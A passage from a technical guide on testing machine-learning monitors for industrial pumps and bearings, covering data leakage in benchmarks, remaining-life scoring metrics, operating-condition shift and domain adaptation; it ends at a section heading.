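On samples from the training bearings, a logistic regression and a small decision tree both scored above 90.3%, which is possible only if a model uses the markers to identify individual bearings. The regression looked better because it can use all the markers at once, while a tree three levels deep can use only a few. On new bearings, the tree did better once training included at least four bearings, so a builder who trusted the leaked scores would have picked the wrong model.

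The team then ran the experiment on three public sets of bearing recordings with an untuned convolutional network. The score is macro AUROC, the ranking score AUROC averaged over the fault types. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results with the vibration's frequency spectrum as input.

| Dataset | New bearings | Training bearings, but a different load, speed or fault severity | Training bearings, repeat recording | Unused part of the training recordings |
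|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 64.3% | 99.96% | not tested | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| University of Ottawa | 90.2% | 94.2% | not tested | 100% |

The CWRU gap probably overstates the effect of leakage. Each model learned from only three recordings, one per fault type. The new bearings also always had pits of a different size from those in training, so some of the fall to 64.3% may come from that difference. The Ottawa gap is smaller partly because the team swapped only some of the test recordings for leaked ones.

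Leakage also made the worse input look better. On Paderborn bearings left out of training, the envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat, scored 77.0% and the ordinary spectrum scored 61.3%. When the test reused the training bearings under a different operating condition, the ordinary spectrum scored higher, at 92.3% against 87.8%.

### Scores on new bearings

Vieira and colleagues also tuned their models and tested them only on new bearings, averaging the results across 100 splits. They compared the network with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest received standard measures, such as the vibration strength at the bearing's fault frequencies. The table gives the network's score with its best input and includes a fourth dataset, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST).

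| Dataset | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Paderborn | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| HUST | 76.9% | 80.5% |
| CWRU | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The simpler method did better on two of the four. Vieira and colleagues suspect that part of deep learning's reputation in this field comes from leaky tests, which favour models that can memorize more.

Even 93.1% may not be good enough for a plant. When set to detect 90% of inner-ring faults in the Ottawa data, the network raised false alarms on 6.5% of the recordings without such a fault. For faults in the cage that holds the balls apart, the false-alarm rate was 46%. At a rate of 6.5%, a monitor that made one decision per pump per month would raise about 47 false alarms a year across the 60 pumps, and two real ones. Plain accuracy would hide this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.7% of pump-months.

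Training on more bearings helped on all four datasets. On the Ottawa data, the team trained with one, two, three or four bearings per fault type and adjusted the number of passes through the data so that every model processed the same number of samples. Scores still rose with the number of bearings.

Vieira and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their computing budget restricted which networks they could try. They had also used some bearings from the 100 test splits for tuning, although they expect the large number of splits to dilute the effect. Because CWRU has only two healthy bearings, they had to train on healthy recordings from one end of the motor and test on those from the other. (Rosa and colleagues put all the healthy recordings in the test set and trained each fault detector using the other fault types as negative examples.) Splitting by bearing also cannot remove flaws in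 data collection, such as electrical interference that appears only in the faulty recordings.

A few studies appear to have split the Paderborn data strictly by bearing and still done very well, including the dataset's original paper, which reported 98.3% accuracy. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but could not reproduce these results. They do not explain the difference, so their low Paderborn scores may not be the best that a fair test allows.

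### How common leaky tests are

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on diagnosing bearing faults with machine learning to see whether practice in the field had changed. They drew ten at random from suitable papers in *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing* and added eight from elsewhere. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split by operating condition (usually load), and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%, and five reported 100%.

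Earlier surveys found similar problems. Rauber, Varejão and colleagues, as cited by Vieira and colleagues, examined studies from 2008 to 2020 and found that 40 of the 41 that used CWRU had designs open to this bias. Wheat and colleagues checked 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found rigorous splits in only six. The problem extends well beyond bearings, and Kapoor and Narayanan counted at least 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields.

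Because of this leakage, a near-perfect published score on CWRU is weak evidence that a method will work on a new bearing, though the method may still be good.

### Leaks in tests of remaining life

Splitting the data by machine is not enough to test a remaining-useful-life (RUL) predictor honestly, because a complete run-to-failure record contains information that nobody has while the machine is still running.

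Scaling can easily leak information from the future into the test. Suppose one pump fails when its vibration reaches 12 mm/s and another when it reaches 20 mm/s. If the builder divides each pump's readings by the highest value in its own record, both pumps fail at exactly 1.0, and the model can predict failure just from how close a reading is to 1. But nobody knows a pump's highest value while it is still working. The builder should calculate scaling values from the training pumps alone and apply them unchanged to the test pumps.

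Some inputs reveal a machine's total life, such as a column that gives each reading's position as a fraction of the whole record. A simulator can also supply quantities that no sensor measures. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) sets rules for testing on N-CMAPSS, the successor to C-MAPSS. It bars models from using the engine's number, the flight number and the simulator's own record of the engine's health. It is less clear whether to exclude running hours, because a plant does know them. But if all the training machines fail at a similar age, a model can score well from running hours alone.

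Tuning on the test set is another common leak. Cheng and Miao do this by reporting the lowest test error that each model reached during training. Plant operators cannot choose when to stop training this way, because they do not know their machines' true remaining lives. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 2,047 benchmark datasets, using held-out data to pick a model or its settings raised the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.045. That increase is small compared with the gaps in the bearing tests, but it can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

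With only 12 failures, the pump plant can train on 11 pumps, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each pump. All tuning must use only the 11 training pumps, for example by leaving out one of them at a time.

Many tests also include only machines that failed. In *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026) used records of 2,444 failed hard disks from the storage company Backblaze and excluded all the disks that had not failed. Such a test cannot show how many healthy disks the model would wrongly predict are about to fail, and most disks in service are healthy.

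The 90 censored pump records can partly fill this gap. Suppose the crew removed a working pump after 14,000 hours, and the model had predicted at 13,000 hours that 200 hours remained. The prediction was at least 800 hours too early. But we can't tell from a censored record whether a prediction was too late, because the failure time is unknown.

Pretrained models can introduce leakage, because their training collections may already contain the public data that a builder uses as a test. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark where this happened with three datasets. On those three, the pretrained models had an advantage of at least 47% over the best models that had not seen the data. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model's advantage was at most 14%. A plant's own unpublished records are a safer test.

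### Scoring a remaining-life prediction

Most studies report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It penalizes predicting a pump's failure ten days too early as much as predicting it ten days too late, but an early prediction wastes part of the pump's life, while a late one lets the pump fail. Salinas-Camus and colleagues criticize the field for concentrating on reducing prediction error, although the purpose of a prediction is to support a maintenance decision.

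The NASA score, which researchers often use with C-MAPSS, penalises late predictions more. *FedCMAPSS* (2026) defines the error d as the predicted remaining life minus the true one. Each prediction then adds

e^(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0 (too early), or e^(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0 (too late),

and a lower total is better. A prediction 20 cycles early adds 3.7, and one 20 cycles late adds 6.4.

The table shows invented predictions from two models for one pump, with time in days.

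| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with 80 days left | 92 | 60 |
| Prediction with 60 days left | 72 | 46 |
| Prediction with 40 days left | 51 | 33 |
| Prediction with 20 days left | 30 | 17 |
| Prediction with 10 days left | 18 | 9 |
| **RMSE** | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| **NASA score** | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| **Prognostic horizon, ±10 days** | 20 | 40 |
| **Alpha-lambda test, α = 0.2, λ = 0.5** | fails | passes |

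Model A has the lower RMSE, but it always predicts failure too late. If the crew trusted its last prediction of 18 days and booked the replacement for two weeks later, the pump would fail four days before the appointment. Model B predicts failure far too early at first but gets close as failure approaches, and the NASA score ranks it higher.

The prognostic horizon is how long before failure the predictions come within a chosen tolerance of the true value and stay there. With a tolerance of ten days, Model B gives the plant 40 days of usable warning and Model A gives 20. The plant can compare this warning time with the time it needs to get a spare.

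The alpha-lambda test checks whether the prediction made at a single moment, a fraction λ of the way from the first prediction to the failure, is within a fraction α of the true remaining life. Halfway through, 40 days remain, so with α = 0.2 a prediction passes if it lies between 32 and 48 days. At the start, with λ = 0, Model A would pass and Model B would fail. The builder should therefore fix λ before seeing any results, at a point where the plant still has time to act.

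The ranking of real models can also depend on the score. In Hakyemez and Gökhan's tests on FD001, a transformer had a lower RMSE than a temporal convolutional network (14.5 cycles against 15.2) but a worse NASA score (349 against 311). They also report directional imbalance, the difference between the percentages of early and late predictions. A model with perfect balance is late half the time, so a low value is not necessarily good. In their comparison of tuning methods, the lowest average imbalance, 1.45, came from the hard disks, where the models predicted poorly.

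The NASA score depends on the unit of time and the number of predictions. Its constants, 10 and 13, suit engine cycles. If a plant applied the formula to hours, one prediction ten days late would add about 26 billion to the score. The score is also a sum, so it grows with the number of predictions. *Causal Inference based Transfer Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that scores are comparable only on the same test set, and *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports an average instead. Hakyemez and Gökhan report scores of up to 55,431 on the hard disks, against about 256 on FD001. They treat the high disk scores as a sign of instability, but the size of the test explains most of the difference if each daily disk record counts as one prediction. The disk test contains 28,308 records and FD001 has 100 test engines, so the average scores per prediction are about 2.0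 and 2.6.

RMSE also depends on which predictions researchers score and how they average the errors. On C-MAPSS, they usually score only the last window of each test engine, as *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) does. On N-CMAPSS, they can score every flight, and *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data* (2025) lists several ways of averaging the results. If the pump builder pooled all windows, a pump that ran for 20,000 hours would count about four times as much as one that ran for 5,000. Averaging within each pump first gives every failure the same weight.

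None of these scores measures how reliable a model's uncertainty estimates are. Checking that requires measuring coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the model's interval.

### How capped labels flatter a score

Most deep-learning papers on C-MAPSS cap the remaining-life label at 125 cycles during training. In Hakyemez and Gökhan's training data, 39% to 49% of the readings have a label of exactly 125.

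Capping the test labels too can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose a pump lasts 20,000 hours, the cap is 2,000 hours, and a model always predicts 2,000, so it never warns of failure. Its error is zero for the first 18,000 hours, and its RMSE over the pump's whole life is only 365 hours. Over the last 2,000 hours, its RMSE is 1,155 hours.

A lower cap makes the score look better still. Cheng and Miao trained an LSTM on one N-CMAPSS subset, DS04, with caps of 52, 43 and 38 flights, and its RMSE fell from 17.3 to 14.0 to 11.9. An engine in that subset lasts about 86 flights. For such an engine, always predicting the average capped label gives errors of 17.3, 13.9 and 11.9. The LSTM therefore seems to have learned only the average, and the lower cap alone cut its error by almost a third.

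Cheng and Miao warn against comparing results that use different caps, but 11 of the 15 earlier N-CMAPSS studies in their comparison do not report a cap. A builder can avoid this problem by stating the cap, giving the error of the best constant prediction next to the model's, and scoring the last stretch of life separately. For the pumps, the builder would report one RMSE for the final 2,000 hours and, for the time before that, the number of times the model wrongly predicts that failure is near.

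## Testing the monitor under changed operating conditions

Testing a monitor on machines held out of training shows how it will do on a new machine that works much like the old ones. But plants also change speeds, buy different pumps and run into new faults. A model that did well on the held-out machines can fail in any of these cases.

This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) traces it to differences in load, speed, temperature and humidity, in the type, placement and calibration of the sensors, and in the design of the machine.

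### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example at the pump plant | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New load or speed | The plant runs its pumps at 1,800 rpm instead of 1,500 | The monitor treats stronger vibration as wear |
| New installation or machine | The crew moves a pump to a softer foundation, or the plant buys another make | Healthy readings start from a different level, so the monitor misjudges how far they have moved |
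| New fault mode | An impeller erodes, after years in which only bearings wore out | The model takes the fault for a stage of bearing wear, or misses it |
| Different life length | A pump on cleaner water lasts 30,000 hours, when none in the training data passed 20,000 | The model predicts failure thousands of hours too soon |

A remedy for one change may not work for another. Measuring a new healthy baseline can correct for a softer foundation, but it doesn't give the model an example of an eroded impeller. Changes also tend to happen at the same time. A new make of pump may differ in vibration level, lifespan and weak points, and a poor result after the switch doesn't show which difference caused it.

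### How load can imitate or hide wear

The healthy two-speed pump in the alarm-limit example averages 2 mm/s at low speed and 4 mm/s at high speed. It spends half its time at each, so its overall average is 3 mm/s. If production increases and the pump spends 80% of its time at high speed, the average rises to 3.6 mm/s, although nothing has worn.

Now suppose that wear adds 0.6 mm/s at both speeds, but demand falls and the pump runs at high speed only 20% of the time. The average is 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.6, or 3.0 mm/s, the same as when the pump was healthy.

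Normalising by operating regime removes this effect. The builder sorts the readings into regimes, here the two speeds, and converts each reading x to

z = (x − μᵣ)/σᵣ,

where μᵣ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation for its regime r. The standard deviation is 0.2 mm/s at either speed, so the worn pump scores 3 at both. With a single scale for the whole record, which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.02, the worn pump at low speed would score −0.4, and so look better than average.

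Researchers commonly normalise sensor readings separately for each operating condition in FD002 and FD004, the two C-MAPSS subsets with six operating conditions. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) uses k-means clustering to group the cycles into six regimes by their three operating settings, then standardises each sensor's readings within each regime using only the training engines' statistics. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) applies the same method to FD004 because changes in altitude, speed and throttle can hide the wear trend when all readings share a single scale.

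It is harder to establish how much normalisation helps. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) points out that an engine's raw history mixes readings from different regimes, so a feature such as the change since the last cycle mostly reflects the change of regime. Researchers who compare a model trained on that history with one trained on normalised data are crediting the scaling with an improvement that may come from the better history. A fairer comparison gives both models the regime labels and a history taken within one regime. The study also warns that a method can reduce squared error and still do worse on scores that penalise late predictions more heavily than early ones.

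Normalising works only for regimes in the training data. If the pump starts running at a third speed, at which a healthy pump vibrates at 5 mm/s, k-means will still assign the reading to the nearest old regime. The score is then (5 − 4)/0.2, or 5, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Scaling can also hide real wear. If every pump in the training data ran at high speed only in its last months, the mean for that regime already includes the effect of wear. Scaling by speed also hides damage when a control system speeds up a pump with an eroded impeller to keep the flow constant, because the higher speed is itself a sign of the damage.

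The simpler alternative is filtering, which means keeping the readings from one regime and discarding the rest. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang did this with the compressors that supply an airliner's cabin air. Their health indicator is the surge margin, the distance between the compressor's operating point and the point where its airflow becomes unstable. Wear reduces the surge margin over thousands of flight hours, but changes in speed during a flight move it by a similar amount. They kept only the high-speed readings from climb and cruise, where the margin responds most to wear, and averaged them over many flight hours.

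Filtering out data from start-up or descent also removes any sign of a fault that appears only in those stages. The choice of operating regime also affects published scores. Cheng and Miao kept only the cruise stage of the simulated N-CMAPSS flights and found that their results depended on the flight stage they selected.

### Training on one fault and testing on two

Salinas-Camus and colleagues tested how well three kinds of model perform on a fault absent from their training data. They trained each model on data from 64 engines in FD001, all with a deteriorating compressor, and first tested it on 16 other engines from the same subset. They then tested it on FD003, where the operating condition is the same but a deteriorating fan is a second cause of failure.

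The LSTM predicts remaining life directly from three successive readings. The adaptive hidden semi-Markov model divides wear into seven states and learns how long engines usually spend in each. It adjusts these expected times if an engine passes through a state faster or more slowly than expected. The particle filter selects the training engines whose readings most resemble the new engine's so far, and starts its 150 estimates from curves fitted to those engines.

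The table gives the error (RMSE) in cycles, and the coverage of intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values.

| Model | Error, FD001 | Error, FD003 | Increase | Coverage, FD001 | Coverage, FD003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 38.1 | 94.3 | 148% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Adaptive hidden semi-Markov model | 34.5 | 81.9 | 137% | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Particle filter | 24.1 | 109.5 | 355% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

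The particle filter was the most accurate of the three models on the familiar fault and the least accurate on FD003, so a builder who chose a model by its results on the familiar fault would have picked the wrong one for FD003. The particle filter depends on finding a similar engine in the training data, and many FD003 engines had no match there. The semi-Markov model could at least correct its timing as an engine aged.

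Coverage was poor for two of the models even before the change. The semi-Markov model kept most of its coverage, but its intervals on FD001 were already too wide to be much use for planning. On FD003 its score for total interval width nearly quadrupled. Some of that increase comes from the score itself, which multiplies each interval's width by the engine's running time and adds up the results. An engine that lasts twice as long therefore scores four times as high with intervals of the same width.

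Many FD003 engines last much longer than those in FD001. The fault mode and the life length changed together, so the results do not distinguish their effects. Longer lives also leave room for larger errors when measured in cycles.

The team also gave each model data from only one sensor, to compare the models on equal terms, but a fan fault might stand out more clearly on a different sensor. The small gap between the LSTM's 148% and the semi-Markov model's 137% shouldn't be used to choose between them either. Giving the semi-Markov model nine states instead of seven cut its error on FD001 from 34.5 to 22.7 cycles, a far larger difference than the one between the two models.

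In a separate test, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the FD001 data. The semi-Markov model's error rose by 8%, the LSTM's by 24% and the particle filter's by 180%, to 67.3 cycles. Coverage fell to 0.92, 0.24 and 0.16 respectively. Because they added the noise to both the training and the test data, the test measured how well each model learns from noisy records rather than how it performs when a sensor becomes noisy after training, which is the more common worry in a plant.

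### Compressors that outlast the training data

For their aircraft compressor study, Zhang, Prakash and Tang had 18 complete service records from a commercial fleet. In their main test, they trained on just two compressors, both from the left side of one aircraft, which had lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 flight hours. They then predicted the remaining life of three others.

The table shows the mean absolute error in flight hours. The two middle columns are for gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The last column is for Gaussian process regression, which predicts from the most similar training examples and gives a range as well as a value.

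| Test compressor | Total life | Boosting, original input | Boosting, corrected input | Gaussian process, corrected input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different aircraft, same type of position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 | 128 |
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 | 1,237 |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 | 761 |

With the original input, the error was 128 hours on the compressor that lasted about as long as the training units and 1,952 hours on the one that lasted about 70% longer. The researchers traced the increase to this input, which was meant to show how far through its life a compressor was. They had left out running hours to discourage the model from relying on age alone. Instead, they supplied the sine and cosine of 2πt/T, where t is the running time and T is a period suited to the training compressors, and a second pair that repeats faster.

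This encoding repeats. If T is 6,600 hours and the faster period is a quarter of that, a compressor at 8,000 hours gets the same values as it did at 1,400 hours, so this input makes it look almost new. Normalising the sensor readings cannot fix this, because the error comes from the time input.

To correct it, the team fitted a straight line to the compressor's surge margin early in its service and extended the line to the level at which the training compressors had been due for removal. They used the resulting estimate of total life as T for that compressor, and re-encoded the training compressors in the same way. The method needs no future data from the compressor.

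The fall in error from 1,952 to 761 hours reflects both this correction and a change of model. The correction alone cut boosting's error to 1,149 hours, a 41% reduction, and switching to the Gaussian process accounts for the rest. The explanation also seems incomplete, because on the same compressor, boosting with only the uncorrected clock input and no wear data had an error of 1,150 hours, as good as the corrected version with every input. Combining the wear features with the uncorrected clock somehow raised the error, but one compressor is too few to say why.

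In a leave-one-out test, the team trained on 17 compressors and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each of the 18 had been left out once. The mean error was 1,276 hours with the original input, 426 with the correction, and 412 with the correction and the Gaussian process. With both, the error stayed below 600 hours on 14 compressors and below 200 on nine, but reached 1,283 hours on the worst. The correction increased the error on two compressors, from 734 to 877 hours on one and from 716 to 1,129 on the other.

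Those two compressors and the one with the worst error had hardly any steady early trend in surge margin, so there was little trend to fit a straight line to. The researchers suggest using a weak early trend as a warning that the prediction is unreliable. But they noticed this pattern after seeing the errors, and it does not hold for another compressor with an error of 962 hours, so the warning needs testing on new machines.

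The errors would probably be larger in service. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours using each compressor's true total life, which nobody knows in advance. For the compressor that lasted 9,665 hours, the early estimate of total life was 21% too high. Even if the model correctly judged that half the life remained, using that estimate would give 5,850 hours instead of about 4,830, and the published figures leave out this error of about 1,000 hours.

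All 18 records also end in a planned removal, not a failure, so the model has learned when airlines remove compressors, even though those compressors might have lasted longer. Although the model was trained on records, it is a hybrid, because knowledge of compressor physics guided the choice of the high-speed regime and the wear features. A plant that understands its machines less well may not get the same results.

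### How domain adaptation works

Correcting an input requires knowing which input is wrong. Domain adaptation is instead meant to make the model insensitive to the change. The builder trains the model on two datasets at once. The source dataset has failure labels, while the target dataset comes from the new conditions and has few or no labels. For the pumps, the source might be run-to-failure records at 1,500 rpm, and the target might be a few months of readings at 1,800 rpm.

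The network has two parts. An encoder turns each window of readings into a short list of numbers, called features, and a predictor turns the features into a remaining life. In the distance-matching version, each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of windows from each speed and compute their features with the same encoder.
2. Predict the remaining life of the 1,500 rpm windows and measure the error, since their labels are known.
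3. Measure the distance between the two sets of features, which requires no labels.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the error plus a chosen weight times the distance.

If this succeeds, the features from the two speeds have the same distribution, and the builder hopes the predictor will then work on both.

A common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a function k that measures how similar two feature lists are, its square is the average similarity within the source, plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between them. It is zero when windows from different speeds are as alike as windows from the same speed. Another method, CORAL, compares how the features vary together. Its distance is

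‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖² / 4d²,

where Cₛ and Cₜ are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, the double bars mean the root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries, and d is the number of features. Covariances ignore averages, so if the higher speed simply added the same amount to every feature, the CORAL distance would be zero and the method would correct nothing.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed distance with a second network, the domain classifier, which predicts from the features the speed at which a window was recorded. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors, and adjusts the encoder to increase those errors while keeping life predictions on the source accurate. Gradient reversal does this by flipping the sign of the classifier's correction before it reaches the encoder. When the classifier is no more accurate than chance, the features no longer reveal the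 speed.

Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, review adversarial training and distance matching. They consider adversarial training better at handling complicated differences between conditions, but harder to tune and sometimes unstable. It can also align some features while ignoring others that indicate wear. Distance matching is simpler and suits moderate changes.

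Both approaches can match data from different stages of wear, because matching overall distributions doesn't ensure that a nearly worn-out pump at one speed is matched with a nearly worn-out pump at the other. Some methods therefore divide the pump's life into stages and match each stage separately. Since the target data has no labels, the model has to estimate which stage each target window belongs to, and wrong estimates lead to wrong matches.

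These methods also need data from the new conditions before they can handle the change. Domain generalisation instead trains a model on varied sources in the hope that it will work on a new one without further adjustment. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* considers this approach more promising for conditions not known in advance.

### The part of the error that nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how wrong an adapted model can be. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a pump will fail within 30 days. Leaving out an allowance for limited samples, the limit for a model h is

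ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ,

where ε_T is the error rate in the target, ε_S is the error rate in the source, and d is a measure of how different the two sets of inputs are. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single model of the chosen type could achieve.

| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source error, ε_S | Failure records from the old conditions |
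| Difference between inputs, d | Readings from both conditions, without failure labels |
| Best joint error, λ | Failure records from both conditions |

A builder can approximate d by training a classifier to separate the two sets of readings. If the classifier mislabels a fraction e_S of the source readings and e_T of the target readings, the estimate is 2(1 − e_S − e_T). Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. A classifier that mislabels 10% of each set gives 1.6, so half of d is already 0.8. If the monitor's source error is 5%, the upper limit on its target error is 85% plus λ, which is too high to be useful in practice. Adaptation is meant to reduce d, but the process doesn't show how λ changes.

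Suppose, for example, that half the source windows come from worn pumps, while the pumps running at the new speed are all healthy. The predictor makes no mistakes on the source, and the encoder matches the two sets of features perfectly. Half the windows from the new speed therefore have features that the predictor classifies as worn. Half the predictions at the new speed are wrong, even though the source error and d are both zero. In the formula, λ is 0.5, but the builder has no labels from the new speed and so cannot calculate it.

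*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point in general terms: bringing the inputs closer together is not enough if no single model does well on both sets. *Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation* (2019), an early application to turbofans, states that the relation between readings and remaining life must be somewhat similar in the two conditions.

The difficulty remains when the monitor predicts a number of hours instead of a yes or no. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the theory to a wide range of error measures, including those for regression. But readings without failure times are compatible with any remaining life, so the builder still has to assume that the old relation between readings and remaining life holds.

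Even a few failures from the new conditions help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted error, with weight α on data from the new conditions and 1 − α on data from the original ones. The shift in conditions adds a term to their upper limit on error under the new conditions, and this term shrinks in proportion to 1 − α. But a high α makes the result depend on very few examples, so the best balance depends on how different the conditions are and how much data each provides.

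### Where adaptation helped and where it hurt

Wang and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods with a network trained only on source data. All used the same small convolutional network, and the settings were chosen without target labels. They tested all 12 transfers from one C-MAPSS subset to another and averaged five runs of each. The table shows the error in cycles for the unadapted network and five of the methods.

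| Method | Average of 12 transfers | FD001 to FD002 | FD001 to FD003 | FD003 to FD001 | Transfers with a higher error than no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 17.2 | 51.5 | 60.8 | – |
| DDC (matches features by MMD) | 22.9 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 25.2 | 0 |
| CORAL (matches covariances) | 29.1 | 23.3 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 4 |
| HoMM (matches higher-order statistics) | 41.0 | 19.7 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 11 |
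| DANN (adversarial) | 26.7 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 43.3 | 4 |
| CADA (adversarial, and preserves target information) | 21.9 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 2 |

For the change from FD001 to FD003, which the three-model study also tested, CADA cut the error from 51.5 to 19.4 cycles. (The two studies' errors aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues scored one prediction per test engine, while the three-model study scored predictions over each engine's whole life.) But across all eight methods, adaptation increased the error in 30 of the 96 results on C-MAPSS and 12 of the 48 on N-CMAPSS.

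Adaptation did harm mainly where the unadapted network already did fairly well. In four of the C-MAPSS transfers, the operating conditions changed but the fault modes stayed the same. The unadapted errors there were 16 to 24 cycles, and adaptation made 21 of 32 results worse. In the other eight transfers, the fault modes changed too. The unadapted errors were 36 to 61 cycles, and adaptation made only 9 of 64 results worse, seven of them with HoMM. The change in operating conditions may have had so little effect because the preprocessing had already accounted for it.

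Wang and colleagues give similar reasons for the failures and add that a method may align noise in the target data. On the N-CMAPSS transfer from subset DS01 to DS03, the unadapted network had an error of 9.4 cycles, lower than all eight methods, whose errors ranged from 9.9 to 12.2. CADA, the best method on C-MAPSS, reduced the error from 19.8 to 7.2 on one N-CMAPSS transfer and increased it from 25.9 to 29.1 on another.

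The ranking of the models also depends on which error measure is used. On C-MAPSS, DDC never had a higher RMSE than the unadapted network, but its NASA score was worse in four of the 12 transfers. In the transfer from FD001 to FD003, DDC reduced RMSE by a third but raised the average NASA score from 176 to 278, so a plant that relied on RMSE would have adopted the model with more dangerous errors.

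These benchmarks may also give adaptation an advantage it would not have in a plant. If researchers remove only the labels from complete C-MAPSS records, the model can still learn what readings look like just before failure. A plant that has just changed the speed of its pumps has readings at the new speed only from pumps that still work. *Improving Semi-Supervised Learning for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation Through Self-Supervision* (2021) tested three ways of using unlabelled C-MAPSS records that contained no readings near failure. Contrary to earlier studies, the extra data did not always improve the predictions, and the best of the three methods did worst when the unlabelled engines showed little wear. Although the study addressed a shortage of labels rather than a change of conditions, adaptation relies on the same kind of data.

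Pretraining on many kinds of machine should also make a model less dependent on one set of conditions, but its results have been mixed too. In *FreqCondNorm*, it helped to classify faults but made life predictions on C-MAPSS worse. With remaining life scaled from 0 to 1, the pretrained model had an RMSE of 0.301 and a mean absolute error of 0.330, compared with 0.273 and 0.230 for a plain convolutional network. One of the pretrained model's figures must be wrong, since a mean absolute error cannot exceed the RMSE of the same predictions, but both are worse than the plain network's. Part of the pretraining trained the model to give similar features to windows from the same machine at different times. That helps it recognize a fault whenever it appears, but it also suppresses the slow change needed to predict remaining life.

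### A test plan for the pumps

Published results are a poor guide to how a plant's own monitor will perform when operating conditions change. Braun and colleagues found that most tests of generalisation use conditions within the range of the training data, and that hardly any study tests really new conditions. For example, a model trained on pumps at 1,500 and 1,800 rpm and tested at 1,650 only has to interpolate. Training at 1,500 and 1,650 and testing at 1,800 is harder, and more useful if the plant plans to run its pumps faster.

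The builder should therefore hold out one kind of difference at a time. Suppose seven of the plant's 12 failed pumps ran at 1,500 rpm and the other five at 1,800 rpm. Suppose also that worn bearings caused eight of the failures and eroded impellers caused the other four.

| Held out | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 11 failed pumps | The remaining pump, repeated for all 12 |
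| Speed | The seven pumps at 1,500 rpm | The five at 1,800 rpm, then the reverse |
| Fault mode | The eight bearing failures | The four impeller failures, then the reverse |
| Life length | The nine shortest-lived pumps | The three longest-lived |

Each split keeps all of a pump's data on one side, which also prevents the leakage between windows of the same pump. However, the training sets differ in size, so the error may be larger at the held-out speed only because the model was trained on seven pumps instead of 11. To check, the builder can also train on seven pumps drawn from both speeds and test on the other five. If the error is just as high, the speed is probably not the cause.

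On every split, the builder should compare the monitor with the same model without adaptation and with a constant prediction. If the builder uses domain adaptation, the target data should stop well before failure, as it would in service. The builder should use the held-out failures only for the final score.

A detector is easier to test in one respect, because the plant can count its false alarms at a new speed after a few weeks of healthy running, without any failures. To measure how many faults the detector misses at that speed, the plant still needs examples of faults.

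The builder should report the worst result of each split next to the average. In the compressor study, the leave-one-out mean error was 412 hours, but the error for one compressor was 1,283 hours. A new machine's error can be larger still. If a thirteenth pump comes from the same population as the 12 in the test, the chance that its error will be larger than any of theirs is 1 in 13. Nobody can calculate that chance for a pump working under other conditions.

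The results determine the range of conditions in which the plant may use the monitor. For each job, the builder lists the speeds, loads, temperatures, pump models and fault modes for which the held-out results were good enough. The limits should cover combinations as well as single values, because a plant may have records at 1,800 rpm and records with liquid at 80°C but none with both.

The monitor's software should compare current conditions with the range covered in the test and mark any prediction made outside that range as unsupported. The crew should then return to scheduled inspections until there is evidence that the monitor's predictions hold under the new conditions. The range should include age, so a pump that has run longer than any in the test is outside it, even if its speed and load were tested. Some changes won't appear in the operating settings, and plant staff will have to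 look for those while the monitor is running.

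## Checking the stated uncertainty of a prediction

A prediction of remaining useful life (RUL) can be wrong even under conditions that the test covered, so plant operators also need to know how large the error is likely to be. Many models give a range with their best guess, but that range can be wrong too and needs its own test. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that a significant share of the machine-learning papers in their review report no uncertainty.

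### Why the lower bound matters most

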